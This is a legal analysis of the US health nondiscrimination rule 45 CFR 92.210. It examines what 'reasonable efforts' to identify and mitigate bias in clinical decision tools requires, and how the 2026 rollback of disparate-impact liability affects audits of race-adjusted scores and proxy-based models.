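# What "Reasonable Efforts" Should Mean in Duties to Audit AI Decision Tools

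## The federal duty to make reasonable efforts and how the regulator explained it

A hospital in the United States that uses a risk score containing the patient's race must make "reasonable efforts" to identify that score and to reduce the risk that using it leads to discrimination. This duty, set out in the federal health regulation 45 CFR 92.210, has applied to hospitals, clinics and health insurers since May 2025. The regulation covers printed flowcharts as well as artificial intelligence (AI). It does not define how much effort is reasonable. Legislators and regulators often leave duties open in this way, and official guidance, professional habit or decided cases then have to establish what they require.

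Suppose the hospital's cardiologists use a score to estimate a patient's risk of heart failure. The score adds up points for age, blood pressure, some laboratory results and the patient's recorded race, and the doctors consider the total when deciding whom to refer to a specialist. The score is a decision tool, meaning any formula, flowchart, score or AI model that supports a decision about a person. (The regulation's term is "patient care decision support tool".) The points for race are a race adjustment because they change the result according to the patient's recorded race. If the hospital checks what information the score uses, how accurate it is for different groups and what happens to patients once doctors act on it, the hospital is auditing the score. Replacing the score, changing the referral threshold or training doctors to read the total with caution would then be mitigation.

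The hospital owes the duty because it takes federal money. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance reform law, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. Providers, insurers and programmes that fall under it are "covered entities". The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote and enforces the regulation that applies Section 1557.

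Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what a person must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, describes a quality of conduct and leaves a judge or an official to decide afterwards, case by case, whether the person met it. Rules are easy to follow and to check, but they work badly in cases their drafters did not foresee. Standards can fit those cases, but nobody knows beforehand exactly what conduct will satisfy them.

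The regulation around 92.210 contains many specific rules. The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), part of the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, requires a covered entity to post its nondiscrimination notice in sans serif type of at least 20 points. The entity must also provide a notice about language help in English and at least 15 other languages, and keep its training records for three years. If it employs 15 or more people, it must appoint a coordinator. A hospital's lawyer could check all of this in an afternoon, but would have only the word "reasonable" to go by when judging the heart failure score.

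### The three paragraphs

Paragraph (a) of 92.210 prohibits a covered entity from discriminating on any of the six grounds through its use of decision tools. It contains no qualification about effort, knowledge or intent.

Paragraph (b) gives a covered entity "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" uses of decision tools that "employ input variables or factors that measure" race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Paragraph (c) then requires the entity to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from using each tool identified under (b).

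The duty in (b) is ongoing, so a hospital that made one inventory in the spring of 2025 and then stopped looking has not met it. Although the official heading of (b) is "Identification of risk", its text requires the hospital to look for inputs. The heart failure score falls under (b) because race is one of its terms, even if nobody has shown that the score has harmed anyone. Paragraph (c) applies only to tools covered by (b), so a tool without any of the six characteristics among its inputs falls outside both duties, however badly it treats one group.

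That gap matters because of proxies, variables that are not themselves race, sex, age or disability but follow one of them closely enough to stand in for it. Commenters on the draft regulation told OCR about algorithms that use a patient's past health spending to predict future need and in consequence under-represent Black patients. Spending does not measure race, so a hospital need not search for such a tool under (b). OCR took up the point in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, where agencies publish their rules and explain them. Section 1557 does prohibit discrimination by proxy, OCR wrote, but given the many possible indirect measures it would not require covered entities to identify every tool that contains one. They should "exercise caution" with tools that are known to use them. The duty to search is therefore narrower than the prohibition in (a), which still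 applies to the spending algorithm. (What counts as discrimination under (a) is a separate and moving question, since HHS in July 2026 ended liability under a neighbouring civil rights law for unintended disparate effects.)

The draft of August 2022 contained only the prohibition, which then applied to "clinical algorithms". OCR asked the public whether to be more specific, for example by explaining what covered entities must do to find and reduce discrimination. Many commenters said it should clarify the steps. OCR responded by adding paragraphs (b) and (c) to the final version of 6 May 2024. These set a standard rather than the steps hospitals had asked for, and hospitals had 300 days from the regulation's effective date of 5 July 2024 to prepare for it.

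### Tools inside and outside the duty

The regulation defines a decision tool as any tool, method or technology, automated or not, that a covered entity uses "to support clinical decision-making". OCR's examples include calculators, equations, flowcharts, eligibility and screening tools, treatment guidance and the software in medical devices. The definition covers AI whether it assists a clinician or acts autonomously. It also covers the older race-adjusted equation for kidney function, which OCR mentions repeatedly.

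One of OCR's examples, a printed triage flowchart, involves no computer. Some hospitals use such charts to follow "Crisis Standards of Care", which are plans for deciding who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone. OCR explained that such a chart can discriminate because it may screen out people with disabilities based on their likely response to life-saving treatment, without an individual assessment or any allowance for the extra time that a disabled or older patient may need to respond.

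The duty covers insurers' tools that affect care. OCR named software for prior authorisation (an insurer's approval of a treatment before paying for it) and software that judges medical necessity. It cited a press investigation of a tool that Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers within the federal programme for older people, used to deny rehabilitation claims without considering enrollees' individual circumstances.

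OCR excluded tools used for billing and other administration, automated medical coding, fraud and waste detection, patient scheduling, facilities and supply management, financial investment and staffing, but only when the activity is unrelated to clinical decisions that affect patient care. Coverage depends on what a tool is used for, so the heart failure score is covered whether it is on a laminated card or in a language model. But in the same notice, OCR mentioned research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed and inadequate care for poorer patients, and it asked for comments on whether to extend 92.210 to such tools.

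Some commenters wanted an exemption for tools meant to improve health equity. OCR replied that covered entities may use tools that identify and address disparities, provided that the use is not itself prohibited discrimination. This reply permits such tools but does not exempt them. A tool that uses recorded race to find patients who have missed out on treatment still has race among its inputs, so under the wording of (b) it belongs in the hospital's inventory.

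### What a hospital must find out

Commenters stressed that hospitals do not design many of the tools they use. OCR accepted that covered entities "may be largely unaware of the datasets" developers used to train their products, and observed that developers may not ordinarily share such information. So a covered entity need not obtain the training data, or other details of a tool's attributes, when it buys or uses a tool.

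The hospital must still exercise what OCR calls "due diligence". OCR expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer about a tool in two situations. The first is when the hospital does not know whether the tool uses variables that measure a protected characteristic but has reason to believe that it does. The second is when the hospital "knows or should know" that the tool could result in discrimination.

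The key phrase is "should know." It refers to what lawyers call constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats a party as knowing what it ought to have known. A hospital therefore cannot defend itself by saying that no one on its staff had read the relevant study if a hospital of its kind should have had someone reading such studies. OCR explained at some length where a hospital ought to look for this information.

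OCR began with its own 2022 draft, which identified tools that may discriminate by race in seven branches of medicine: cardiology, cardiac surgery, obstetrics, urology, oncology, endocrinology and pulmonology. The cardiology entry covered tools that assess the risk of heart failure, so the hospital in the example has been on notice for years. OCR also mentioned warnings from other parts of HHS, including a 2023 report on healthcare algorithms and racial disparities from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and a safety communication from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood.

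OCR next listed peer-reviewed journals as a source of information. It cited a study in which pulse oximeters overestimated oxygen levels more often in patients from minority groups, so doctors were slower to recognise Black patients' need for COVID-19 treatment. It also cited an open database by Shyam Visweswaran and colleagues, who searched for clinical algorithms that include race or ethnicity. They found 39 risk calculators, six laboratory tests with race-based reference ranges, one race-based therapy recommendation and 15 medicines with race-based recommendations. OCR also listed medical and hospital associations, insurers' associations, nonprofit organisations that work on AI, and news reports of reliable studies. The last source was developers' own disclosures, which another HHS rule requires for some certified health software.

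These sources are useful to a hospital examining an old formula that researchers have debated in print, but they offer very little on a commercial AI model released last month, because nobody has yet published anything about it. The hospital then depends on what the developer will tell it. In its 2024 explanation, OCR does not say what a hospital should do when the developer declines to answer.

### The factors OCR will weigh

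OCR wrote that it would assess each allegation case by case. In judging whether a covered entity made reasonable efforts to identify its tools under (b), it "may consider, among other factors", the following four:

1. The covered entity's size and resources. OCR's illustration is that it would likely expect more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a smaller provider without them.
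2. Whether the covered entity used the tool in the manner or under the conditions that the developer intended and regulators approved (where approval applies), or instead adapted or customised it.
3. Whether the covered entity received product information from the developer about the potential for discrimination, or identified that the tool's inputs include race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
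4. Whether the covered entity has a methodology or process for evaluating the tools it adopts or uses. This may include seeking information from the developer, reviewing medical literature, obtaining information through medical associations, or analysing comments and complaints about tools.

The list gives no weights or thresholds, so a clinic with six doctors cannot tell from it whether reading one database a year is enough. Size matters again under (c). When smaller providers worried about the burden, OCR replied that the section applies to everyone, but that size and resources will affect whether their mitigation was reasonable.

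The third factor can give hospitals a reason not to question their suppliers, because any information about discrimination they collect raises what OCR can expect them to do next. The fourth factor gives them a reason to ask, since a hospital with no process for evaluating tools has nothing to show an investigator. So does the idea that a hospital is answerable for what it should have known. But OCR did not rank the factors, and it is hard to say how it would treat a small clinic that never thought to ask. Of the four, a process for evaluating tools is the easiest for a hospital to put in place, so it is the natural place to begin.

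These factors appear only in OCR's explanation, which a later director could revise without amending 92.210. OCR could have put them in the regulation itself. For interpreters and translation, the same set of regulations requires "reasonable steps" and directs the head of OCR to give "substantial weight" to the nature and importance of the communication at issue.

### What counts as mitigation

Once a tool is in the inventory, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of bias from its use. Commenters had asked OCR to require specific measures, including staff training, written policies, notices to patients, requests that developers assess their inputs for discrimination, and annual reports to OCR. OCR agreed that many of these would be best practices but declined to require any of them. It reasoned that hospitals cannot always eliminate the risk of bias and that the tools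 serve important functions in health care. It concluded that a duty of reasonable efforts struck the right balance between the risk and the burden.

OCR gave examples instead. A covered entity that uses the race-adjusted kidney equation could switch to the revised equation without race, or could take steps to ensure that staff follow proper protocols when they use the old one. More generally, a covered entity could write policies on how it uses tools in decisions, monitor the tools' effects, develop ways to handle complaints and train its staff. The second kidney option is much weaker than the first, because it leaves the race adjustment in place and relies on staff to handle it properly. OCR did not state when the weaker option would be good enough.

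OCR did give some guidance on how the effort should vary with the input. Race is "highly suspect" and may bring greater scrutiny. Age is common in clinical tools and more likely to have a purpose that evidence supports. A hospital's mitigation for age may consist of justifying the variable, by showing that it is clinically indicated in that tool or that its use follows evidence-based practice that does not discriminate. The heart failure score uses both race and age. A short, well-referenced memorandum might be enough for the age points. The hospital should expect to do much more for the race points, though OCR did not specify how much.

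OCR returned to the subject on 10 January 2025 in a letter to covered entities, HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The letter repeats the four factors in slightly shorter form and adds a fifth, the information available at the time of use, to determine whether the covered entity had notice of a potentially discriminatory use. The fifth factor protects hospitals from being judged in hindsight. An investigator would compare a hospital's conduct in 2025 with what the hospital could have read in 2025, and would disregard a study published two years later.

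The letter is also more concrete about method. It suggests that a hospital find tools by keeping an internal register of its AI uses, having its purchasing staff ask vendors about input variables, and preferring products whose vendors disclose them. If a vendor will not supply the information, IT staff could test a new tool before use by checking whether its output varies with the patient's race, sex, age or disability. For the heart failure score, a tester would enter the same patient twice, changing only the recorded race, and compare the totals. This test takes little effort and reliably exposes a race adjustment, but it cannot expose a proxy, because the proxy keeps its value when the tester changes the race field.

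For mitigation, the letter's suggestions include letting staff override a tool's result and report it, auditing tools in "real world" conditions, reviewing past decisions by tools that the hospital has identified as risky, and telling patients about those tools. The letter uses the word "may" for the whole list. OCR therefore recommends audits, but neither the regulation nor the letter expressly requires them.

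Two of the letter's worked examples go further than the text they illustrate. On the kidney equation, OCR wrote that a covered entity that keeps using it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as "Black" do not lose referrals, places on transplant lists or other services for which they would have qualified had the clinician selected "non-Black". That comes close to a test of results, in which the entity runs the equation both ways and checks whether any patient loses by the difference. For the pulse oximeter, OCR suggested teaching staff that readings may be too high in patients of colour and training them to look at further signs of respiratory distress. The advice is medically sensible, but a pulse oximeter has no input that records the patient's race, so it is not obvious how it falls under (b), and (c) covers only the tools that (b) identifies. The letter describes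 (b) as a duty to identify the *risk* of discrimination from tools with such inputs, which is closer to the paragraph's heading than to its words, and even this description does not clearly fit the oximeter. A hospital that follows the wording alone could make a respectable argument for leaving oximeters out of its inventory. But it would be ignoring a device that OCR has named as a hazard in two documents, and paragraph (a) would still apply to how it uses them.

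### The objection that nobody can audit everything

Providers had argued that it was infeasible to audit every algorithm in a health programme, according to the comments that OCR summarised in the Federal Register. They said they rely on the developer's statement of what a tool is for and are unlikely to know how it works inside. They objected that the regulation would force them to police their own supply chains, and expected the extra steps to add to clinicians' workload and burnout. They also feared liability for discrimination they had been unaware of. One commenter proposed that a physician should be liable only when a reasonable physician "knows or should have known" that the algorithm uses inputs and logic that are likely to result in discrimination. Others wanted developers to share the liability or to be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. One asked for a safe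 harbor that would protect anyone who uses a tool within its intended purpose from liability.

OCR conceded the first point. It recognised that finding the discriminatory potential in every use of every tool is difficult, and explained that (b) therefore asks only for reasonable efforts to identify tools by their inputs. Reading a list of input variables takes much less work than measuring a tool's accuracy across groups of patients, so the complaint of infeasibility is weak unless developers withhold the inputs. But (c) requires reasonable mitigation for every entry in the resulting inventory, which will be long because, by OCR's own account, age is likely to be prevalent in these tools. Mitigation under (c) can therefore take up the labour saved under (b), though OCR's assurance that a variable like age may need little more than a justification limits this.

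OCR changed its position less on liability. It declined to impose strict liability on covered entities, including developers that are themselves covered entities, but said each covered entity is responsible for its own compliance regardless of the developer's liability. It did not adopt the safe harbor and instead made use as the developer intended one of four factors. FDA review does not settle whether an entity has complied either, because an approved device can still introduce bias when hospitals use it.

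OCR did not write the commenter's reasonable-physician proposal into the regulation as a limit on liability, but it used nearly the same words in its explanation to describe when a covered entity should start asking questions. It also set a lower threshold. The commenter would have attached liability to knowledge that discrimination was *likely*, while OCR expects inquiries once a hospital should know that a tool *could* result in discrimination. OCR did not squarely answer whether a hospital can still breach the flat prohibition in (a) if it made every reasonable effort and neither knew nor should have known of a problem. Its rejection of strict liability suggests that it would hesitate to find a violation, but the wording of (a) does not rule one out.

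### Guidance and enforcement since 2024

Section 92.210, which covers decision tools, is still in force. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. In June 2026 OCR listed the affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026). Section 92.210 is not among them, and OCR stated that the other provisions "remain in force". The government's online text, current to 16 July 2026, includes all three paragraphs of the section unchanged.

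The January 2025 letter remains OCR's only guidance on paragraphs (b) and (c) since the regulation, and it has less authority than the regulation. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out to clients that the letter is "not the law". It also dates from the last days of the previous administration. In HHS's *Notice of Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents* of January 2026, OCR's current director, Paula Stannard, disavowed earlier documents that included letters on abortion and foster care and guidance on distributing COVID-19 vaccines, but not the AI letter. A hospital can still reasonably follow the AI letter, though nobody outside OCR knows how firmly the current leadership supports it.

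OCR has published no decision or settlement under paragraph (b) or (c). Its recent civil rights work has concerned other subjects. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that OCR had found violations of Section 1557 in admissions to Duke's medical school. On the same day, HHS (2026) reported an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its communication with a deaf patient in the emergency department. Another letter to providers, HHS's *OCR Dear Colleague Letter on Civil Rights Protections Against Antisemitic Discrimination*, is also unrelated to decision tools.

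The regulation's design may partly explain the silence. OCR relies heavily on complaints, and patients are unlikely to complain about a score they don't know exists. Commenters had asked OCR to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, but OCR refused, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools. Other commenters warned that such discrimination is too hidden and systemic to produce many complaints. OCR answered that it would also open compliance reviews on its own initiative, but it has not announced any under these paragraphs.

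In a case against a hospital, OCR would first ask whether the hospital took reasonable steps to find out that the tool measures a protected characteristic. If the hospital had identified the tool, OCR would then ask whether it made reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk. OCR has also said it will consider whether a hospital pressed its staff to follow a tool against their own clinical judgment. The hospital has to cooperate, and if it fails to supply the information OCR requests, OCR may find a violation on that ground alone after trying to settle the matter voluntarily. According to HHS's description of the complaint procedure, OCR first tries to resolve a violation through a voluntary agreement on corrective action. If that fails, it issues a formal letter of findings, which may lead to a referral to the Department of Justice or to steps to cut off federal funds.

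The nearest thing to a precedent predates 92.210. During the COVID-19 pandemic, OCR investigated complaints that states' Crisis Standards of Care discriminated against disabled and older patients. It analysed each state's plan on its own facts and gave the states extensive technical help with revisions, and six states revised their plans. In 2024, OCR cited those investigations as an example of how it would proceed under the new section. The investigations produced no general test of how much effort is enough.

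## Which discrimination the efforts must reduce

Whether a hospital has done enough to reduce discrimination depends on what discrimination means. Suppose the hospital deletes the race points from its heart failure score and finds a year later that fewer Black patients are reaching a specialist than before. The hospital has ended discrimination in the sense of treating patients differently because of their race, but it may have worsened discrimination in the sense of unjustified harm to a racial group from any cause. Section 92.210 does not specify which meaning applies, and the federal government changed its own position on which applies to race in July 2026.

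### Treatment, impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It requires intent, but in law an intent to differentiate is enough, whatever the motive. An organisation that knowingly applies one formula to Black patients and another to everyone else has that intent, even if it hopes to help Black patients.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, regardless of intent. A gap in outcomes is not enough to prove it. In employment law, where courts have developed the idea furthest, a claimant first shows that a practice falls more heavily on one group. The employer can respond that the practice serves a real business need, but the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less harm. CHLPI's *Administration Takes New Approach to Non-Discrimination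 Laws That Could Weaken Protections* (2025), a newsletter from Harvard Law School's health law centre, gives the example of a city that promotes police officers only by multiple-choice exam although equally valid tests of competence exist. If the exam produces racially lopsided results, the city can be liable without proof of bias.

Proxy discrimination is a mechanism, and its legal consequence depends on how the proxy got into the tool. If a lender avoids certain postcodes because Black families live there, courts treat that as disparate treatment, just as if the lender had openly used race. A model trained to predict missed payments may mark down the same postcodes only because they improve its predictions, without anyone having thought about race. Applicants lose the same loans, but they can challenge the model only for its effects. Accidental proxies are common in machine learning because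 training gives weight to any variable that predicts well.

### How the definitions apply to three tools

The heart failure score is the easy case because its total depends on the patient's recorded race. Using it therefore treats patients differently because of race, which is clear without outcome statistics. National Law Review, a legal news site, reported OCR's view that such inputs may create or contribute to discrimination. Whether the score also has a disparate impact depends on how a high total affects the patient's care. Extra points help patients if they speed up a referral but harm them if they rule out an operation.

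A model that predicts cost instead of need gives nearly the reverse result. An insurer might offer extra nursing support to the patients whom a model expects to be most expensive, without using race as an input. But if the health system has spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model will rank them lower and they will miss out on the support. A claimant arguing from effects would have a strong case. The insurer could say that it needs to forecast costs, but the programme exists to help sick people, and a model that predicts illness would serve that purpose better. A claimant arguing from treatment would have almost no case unless someone had chosen spending because it stands in for race.

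A triage flowchart can fall under any of the definitions, depending on its wording. A chart that names severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator is disparate treatment. A chart that uses a patient's need for help with washing and dressing names no disability, but that need is so close to a description of one that it works as a proxy. A chart that ranks patients by how fast they improve on the ventilator is neutral on its face but most disadvantages people whose condition slows recovery. Disability law also requires organisations to make reasonable modifications for disabled people, so applying one chart identically to everybody can itself be discrimination. None of the three definitions captures this requirement well.

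### How Section 1557 borrows from older statutes

Section 1557 takes its grounds and enforcement mechanisms from four older statutes instead of defining discrimination itself. Race, colour and national origin come from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, sex from Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972, disability from Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, and age from the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. The regulations around 92.210 likewise require recipients of federal money to comply with the specific prohibitions in HHS's regulations under each of the four statutes. A change to one of those older regulations can therefore alter what Section 1557 requires of a hospital, even if 92.210 stays the same.

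Title VI prohibits "discrimination" in federally funded programmes and does not mention effects. But the first regulations under it, which HHS's predecessor issued in December 1964, prohibited recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided who could enforce that kind of provision. Alabama gave its driving-licence tests only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued, arguing that the policy had a discriminatory effect on people of foreign origin. She lost 5–4. The majority accepted that private people may sue to enforce Title VI itself, but held that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. It reasoned that the right to sue does not extend to regulations against discriminatory effects, because they forbid conduct that the statute permits.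 The majority assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After 2001, patients passed over because of the cost-predicting model's racial effects could complain to OCR but could not sue under Title VI.

Section 1557 might have offered a way around this, because Congress passed it nine years later and it covers all the grounds in a single sentence. A federal district court suggested in 2015 that one standard should apply to every claim under it. Most later courts have disagreed and have applied the rules of whichever older statute covers the alleged ground of discrimination. CHLPI similarly reports that most legal experts agree that patients can sue under Section 1557 but must proceed under one of the four statutes, which differ on whether patients can argue from effects.

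Even a patient with a good claim may have little to gain from suing. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a physiotherapy provider had refused to provide a sign language interpreter for a deaf and legally blind woman. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot recover damages for emotional distress under these funding statutes. A patient who missed a referral but cannot prove a financial loss may therefore find no lawyer willing to take the case. So the meaning of "reasonable efforts" depends heavily on what OCR chooses to enforce.

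### The end of effects liability under Title VI

Federal agencies gave up that power over racial effects in stages. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025), which coordinates Title VI across the government, removed the effects provisions from its own regulations on 10 December. HHS announced the same change on 23 July 2026, effective immediately. The Education Department dropped its effects provisions the same day (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

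According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers for older people, HHS removed the prohibition on criteria with discriminatory effects. It also removed a requirement that recipients take affirmative action to overcome their own past discrimination, and a provision that let them give "special consideration" to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

Title VI authorises agencies to issue regulations that "effectuate" its prohibition. The Department of Justice argued that if the prohibition covers only intentional discrimination, a regulation that forbids far more does not effectuate it. The department added that agencies can no longer rely on judges to defer to a generous reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024).

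The constitutional argument bears directly on audits. According to the Department of Justice, a recipient may not know that its practices produce unequal outcomes until it investigates. The department argues that effects liability therefore makes the recipient pay for an impact analysis and then pushes it to use race to even out the results, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. HHS similarly said that the old provisions encouraged "racial balancing" by organisations that wanted to lower their enforcement risk. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, promised not to press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". On this view, audits are a burden the old rules imposed, whereas OCR's letter of January 2025 recommended them.

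Critics dispute this reading of the statute. *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (Rosenbaum, 2026) criticised the Justice Department's rule six months before HHS acted. Sara Rosenbaum, a health law professor, called the claim that Title VI specifically prohibits intentional discrimination a misrepresentation, since the text prohibits "discrimination" without qualification. She argued that the officials who wrote the first regulations understood what Congress had just done, and that Congress needed an effects test because a welfare programme's design can exclude people without anyone intending it. She credited the test with influencing where hospitals put their services and whether they provide interpreters. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, stressed that the old rules let communities challenge delays and poor access without having to prove explicit intent.

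Rosenbaum is right about the words of the statute, but "misrepresentation" is too strong, because the Supreme Court has read those words the government's way since 1978 and repeated that reading in *Sandoval*. Her historical argument is better. In *Loper Bright* itself, the Court told judges to give particular respect to interpretations that an agency adopted soon after a statute passed and held consistently, and the effects provision dates from five months after Title VI became law. The practical loss is harder to estimate. The Department of Justice described its enforcement against discriminatory effects since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". Across five financial years, it counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds among its funding recipients, compared with some 5,900 awards in 2023 alone.

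Both departments issued their rules without inviting public comment. The Justice Department relied on an exception for matters relating to grants and benefits, and a challenger could contest its use for a change this large. No court appears to have ruled on the HHS rule by early December 2026. Litigation is further along in lending, where Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that a civil rights group had filed a second suit against the consumer finance regulator's parallel rollback. CHLPI predicted in May 2025 that HHS would rewrite the Section 1557 regulations as well, but HHS does not appear to have proposed a rewrite that would change 92.210.

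### Disparities as evidence of intent

HHS said in its July announcement that OCR will still consider statistical disparities, "along with other evidence", when deciding whether someone discriminated intentionally. The Department of Justice took the same position, and kept a regulation under which recipients should have available for inspection racial and ethnic data on their beneficiaries. So a gap in outcomes no longer makes a hospital liable under these regulations, but an investigator can still use it to support an accusation of intentional discrimination.

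Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s address how courts decide whether discrimination was intentional. *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977) allows a court to infer intent from circumstances, including a practice's effects, its history and any departure from usual procedure. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the decision-maker must have acted at least partly *because of* the harm to the group, and merely foreseeing the harm is not enough. An insurer that learns its cost model passes over Black patients, and keeps the model because a replacement is expensive, has probably not discriminated intentionally under *Feeney*. But it has certainly weakened its legal position, particularly if its own analysts recommended the replacement and managers suppressed their memo.

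This gives hospitals' lawyers a reason to discourage audits, because a hospital that never measures outcomes by race has no record of disparities to hand over. The government has sent mixed signals about such audits. In July 2025, five months before the Justice Department's rule, the Attorney General issued guidance to funding recipients. According to *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, a client note from the law firm Pillsbury, the guidance recommended that they evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. Pillsbury saw a tension with the new rule. The two are easier to reconcile if the guidance was aimed at deliberate proxies, since choosing a criterion as a stand-in for race is disparate treatment, and unequal outcomes are often the first sign of it. A hospital can cite the guidance if asked why it examined outcomes by race.

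### What remains of the duty for each ground

**Race, colour and national origin.** The July 2026 rule changes less in paragraphs (b) and (c) of 92.210 than the headlines suggested, because those paragraphs apply to tools with a protected characteristic among their inputs. A race term in a clinical formula is a racial classification, and Title VI still prohibits those unless they pass strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The Constitution imposes that test on governments, and the Supreme Court reads Title VI as extending it to private recipients of federal money. Courts have barely considered whether a clinical race adjustment could pass. An administration that wants colour-blind law also has reason to object to the race points in the heart failure score, so a hospital would be unwise to treat the rule as permission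 to keep them.

OCR also still pursues race discrimination where it sees different treatment. In September 2026, HHS announced findings against Duke's medical school that cite both Title VI and Section 1557. Title VI liability for discriminatory effects had ended by then, so the findings presumably rest on intent.

Only the general prohibition in (a) ever covered the cost-predicting model. Now that the Title VI regulations no longer mention effects, the most natural reading is that (a) does not reach unintended racial effects either. One could argue otherwise because Section 1557 is a separate statute, HHS amended only its Title VI regulations, and Rosenbaum regards disparate impact as a core feature of Section 1557's design. A court might accept that argument, but OCR is unlikely to make it, and *Sandoval* is an obstacle for most private plaintiffs. State AI laws may fill part of the gap.

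**Disability.** Discriminatory effects still matter a good deal in disability law. HHS's regulations under Section 504 have long prohibited methods of administration that have such effects. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court assumed that the statute reaches at least some unintended effects and asked whether disabled people had "meaningful access" to the benefit. Appeals courts have since divided over private suits based on such effects. *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe*, in which patients with HIV objected to an insurance plan that made them get their drugs by mail order, might have settled the matter. The Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, as CHLPI recounts.

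The triage chart does not depend on that answer. OCR noted in its January 2025 letter that decision tools can also raise issues under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), but did not discuss that law further. The ADA prohibits private hospitals from applying eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary for the service. This prohibition is in the statute, so no agency can remove it. The government's constitutional objection is also much weaker here, because courts do not apply strict scrutiny to distinctions based on disability, and disability law often requires such distinctions. HHS is willing to narrow its disability regulations in other respects. The National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026) criticised a final rule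 that reduces protection for people with gender dysphoria.

**Age.** The Age Discrimination Act is the most permissive of the four statutes. It allows an organisation to consider age where reasonably necessary to its normal operation or to a statutory objective, and it allows distinctions based on reasonable factors other than age. An age term that improves a prediction of heart failure will usually fit within those exceptions, which explains why OCR thought a written justification might be enough mitigation. HHS's regulations under the Act still cover actions with a discriminatory effect. However, a private plaintiff must first go through the agency's complaint process and can then ask a court only to stop the violation, so organisations face little risk of paying damages.

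**Sex.** Title IX repeats Title VI's prohibition almost word for word, with "sex" in place of race, colour and national origin. A court that followed *Sandoval* closely would probably conclude that private plaintiffs cannot sue over unintended effects on women, and HHS could use the same reasoning to narrow its own enforcement. An explicit sex term is easier to defend than a race term because courts apply a less demanding test to sex classifications, and many clinical formulas include sex to account for measurable physical differences. The hospital should still be able to say what difference the term represents. A term that merely reproduces past under-treatment of women would be hard to defend under any test.

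### Whether mitigation can itself discriminate

Suppose an audit shows that the heart failure score misses more sick Black patients than sick white ones, and the hospital lowers its referral threshold from 50 points to 45 for Black patients only. More Black patients then get the care they need. But a Black patient and a white patient who both score 47 are now treated differently because of their race, which is disparate treatment by the plainest definition.

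*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at American universities, makes such a policy very hard to defend. The Supreme Court held that equal protection cannot mean one thing for one person and something else for a person of another colour. A further difficulty comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost no minority candidates would have won promotion. The Court called this disparate treatment, which the city could excuse only with strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. *Ricci* was an employment case, but if its reasoning also applies to hospitals, the July 2026 rule takes away this excuse, because a hospital cannot say that it used race to avoid liability where effects create no liability.

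HHS has also deleted the "special consideration" provision that such a hospital might once have cited. The law firm Saul Ewing warned clients that the Justice Department intends to use the False Claims Act against institutions that falsely certify compliance with civil rights laws. The Act provides for triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue.

But most mitigation does not work this way. Deleting a race term stops the hospital from classifying patients by race. An audit sorts data by race but does not change any patient's care. In *Ricci*, the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to every group. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), it added that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a problem by race-neutral means. Replacing cost with illness in the nursing model is race-neutral. The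 new model ranks every patient by how sick they are, so a white patient whose past care cost little moves up the list for the same reason as a Black patient.

The reply is convincing for changes that make a tool better at its stated job. It is weaker if a hospital tries twenty neutral variables and keeps whichever one most increases the share of Black patients, because an investigator could call that variable a deliberate proxy. The hospital can best protect itself by recording, when it makes the change, a clinical reason that would justify it even if nobody had compared the groups.

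A threshold that differs by race probably fails legal scrutiny in ordinary use. The only exception the Department of Justice acknowledges is a narrowly tailored remedy for identified past discrimination, which might cover patients whom a hospital's own race-adjusted formula had disadvantaged. A hospital that only wants to stop missing sick people can lower the threshold to 45 for everyone, which requires more specialist appointments but doesn't classify patients by race.

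## Weighing the cost of an audit against the harm it prevents

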